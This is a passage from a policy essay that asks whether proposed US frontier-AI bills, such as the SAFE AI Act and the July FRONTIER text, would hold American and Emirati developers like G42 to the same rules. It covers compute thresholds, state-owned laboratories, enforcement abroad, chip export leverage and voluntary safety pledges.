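The Senate draft is harder to classify because it would let the secretary test American models but, as reported, would not guarantee any tests. If auditors visited OpenAI once in five years while G42 had to submit every release, the double standard would remain in practice.

Only the SAFE AI Act offers a real counterpart to a ceiling on training abroad, and it would only authorize one, so American developers would have no limit until CAISI set it. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER text could halt a single dangerous project, whereas a standing ceiling would limit the size of every project.

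None of these bills changes premise 2 today. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

### The two training runs under one rule

Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and applied it to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and either sells it in the United States or uses American chips. The companies in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco that each planned a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have the same duties. If CAISI limited single runs to 2 × 10²⁶, both would have to cut their runs by a third. If it set no limit, both could start without permission.

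The change would be larger for the San Francisco company. It could no longer choose its own tests and pass mark, and an evaluator would examine the model even if the company meant to use it only internally. The Abu Dhabi company would no longer need special permission, which was the hardest part of the earlier condition to justify. It would also no longer gain anything by becoming American.

The Emirati company would still have more to fear from the same rule than the San Francisco company. Government evaluators in San Francisco would work for the company's own government, while those in Abu Dhabi would be foreign officials with access to the secrets of a company that competes with American ones.

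Independent evaluators would reduce this problem. The July FRONTIER text requires them to hold a federal license and be independent of the AI industry, but its definition does not require them to be American, so a Singaporean organization could in principle qualify and test both companies' models. Washington would still control the license, so a recipient with reason to fear American pressure might want its own government to help choose the evaluator.

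Even if a US rule bound every developer, the Emirati company would still have no representation in Congress. It could fairly complain that Americans had written a rule for the world. The Trump administration is badly placed to dismiss that complaint, because it objected when European legislators wrote rules for American companies.

### State-owned developers

A neutral rule can still miss developers owned by a state. The tiers in the July FRONTIER text require both high revenue and high spending. A state laboratory that had spent $12 billion of public money but earned only $40 million would fall outside the top two tiers. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or an independent assessment. An American start-up funded by investors could avoid the same requirements, so the text does not favor either country. The gap is still dangerous because a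 model's ability to help with a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue.

The bill counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, including companies under common control through an intermediary. A laboratory held through a sovereign wealth fund might therefore have to count the revenue of the fund's other companies, while one owned directly by a ministry might not. Congress could remove the uncertainty by placing developers in the tier if they have either high revenue or high spending.

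State ownership is less of an obstacle in court than it may seem. American law generally gives foreign states immunity from lawsuits but makes an exception for their commercial activity in the United States, which would normally include selling access to a model. In 2023 the Supreme Court also held that the statute on sovereign immunity did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution. The more serious problem is in the developer's own country, where the government that should supervise the laboratory may also own it and want its model released quickly. This is a good reason to insist on an outside evaluator for any developer owned by its regulator, including an American company in which the federal government held a controlling stake.

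### Enforcement abroad

European privacy law shows that it can be easier to impose a duty on a foreign company than to enforce it. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the European Union and disputed that the law applied to it. Because earlier fines had not changed the company's behavior, the Dutch regulator began considering whether to hold its directors personally liable.

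Rules are much easier to enforce against a frontier developer with many European or American customers, because it has income and often offices there. Like Clearview, a laboratory without foreign customers would be harder to regulate from abroad. The United States could deny it new chips, which few regulators elsewhere can do. Enforcing the common rule against such a laboratory would therefore still depend on the export license, and the demand would again come with a threat to cut off its chips.

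Withholding chips from a Gulf company would be defensible if American developers faced a comparable loss. Under the July FRONTIER text, an American company that defied an emergency order could face daily penalties large enough to matter. One that merely failed an audit would have much less to fear, so a Gulf company should not lose its chips for the same failure. If governments also withheld chips from domestic developers that reject oversight, as Belfield suggests, the penalties would match almost exactly.

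Inspection is also difficult because American officials cannot enter a data center in Abu Dhabi without consent, and even a willing company may need its government's permission to admit them. The Gulf deals suggest that the UAE will accept inspections in return for chips, at least when the purpose is to prevent the chips from being diverted. Testing an unreleased model would be more intrusive than counting hardware, but the evaluator could do much of it remotely with access from the developer.

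### Thresholds that only American companies meet

A neutral threshold may apply to very few foreign companies. The top tier of the July FRONTIER text, set at $10 billion in AI spending, would cover the largest American developers and, for now, probably few others. A critic might say that the rule is not universal in practice.

A threshold that mainly caught American companies would not support the charge of a double standard, because it would bind them more than their foreign competitors. It would also be fair to those companies if it tracked danger, because a Gulf developer would come under the same duties once it grew. It would be unfair if legislators had chosen the figure to spare a foreign competitor with equally dangerous models. American officials who suspect Europe of targeting their companies should ask whether the European threshold tracks danger or was chosen to spare European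 competitors. The evidence is mixed, because most of the largest developers are American, but the Act also covers European ones, and the French company Mistral signed the code.

Technical progress is a bigger problem for the rule than where developers are based. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The July FRONTIER text lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a company that learned to build a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not be covered, wherever it was based. The rule would still treat domestic and foreign developers alike, but it would cover fewer and fewer of the models it was written for. A better rule would let the regulator add models based on their capabilities, as the European Act lets the Commission do.

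### Pledges presented as duties

The United States might also try to satisfy critics with a rule that only appears to apply equally. For example, it could invite G42 to sign the September 2026 accord and announce that American and Emirati developers had accepted the same obligations. The invitation would be fair, since both could withdraw without a penalty. But if G42 had to sign to get its chip license, the accord would be binding for G42 while remaining voluntary for American developers.

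OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the White House commitments, testing agreements with CAISI and the European code as evidence that much of a safety framework already exists. The work these involve is useful, and a company that has done it will find a statute easier to follow. But a developer that refuses the White House commitments breaks no law, while one that refuses the European code, as Meta did, must still meet the duties in the AI Act.

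In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Government standards matter because a statute can still let companies choose their own commitments, as California's does by letting developers write the safety frameworks they must follow. A common rule therefore has to set the minimum safety standard as well as the paperwork requirements.
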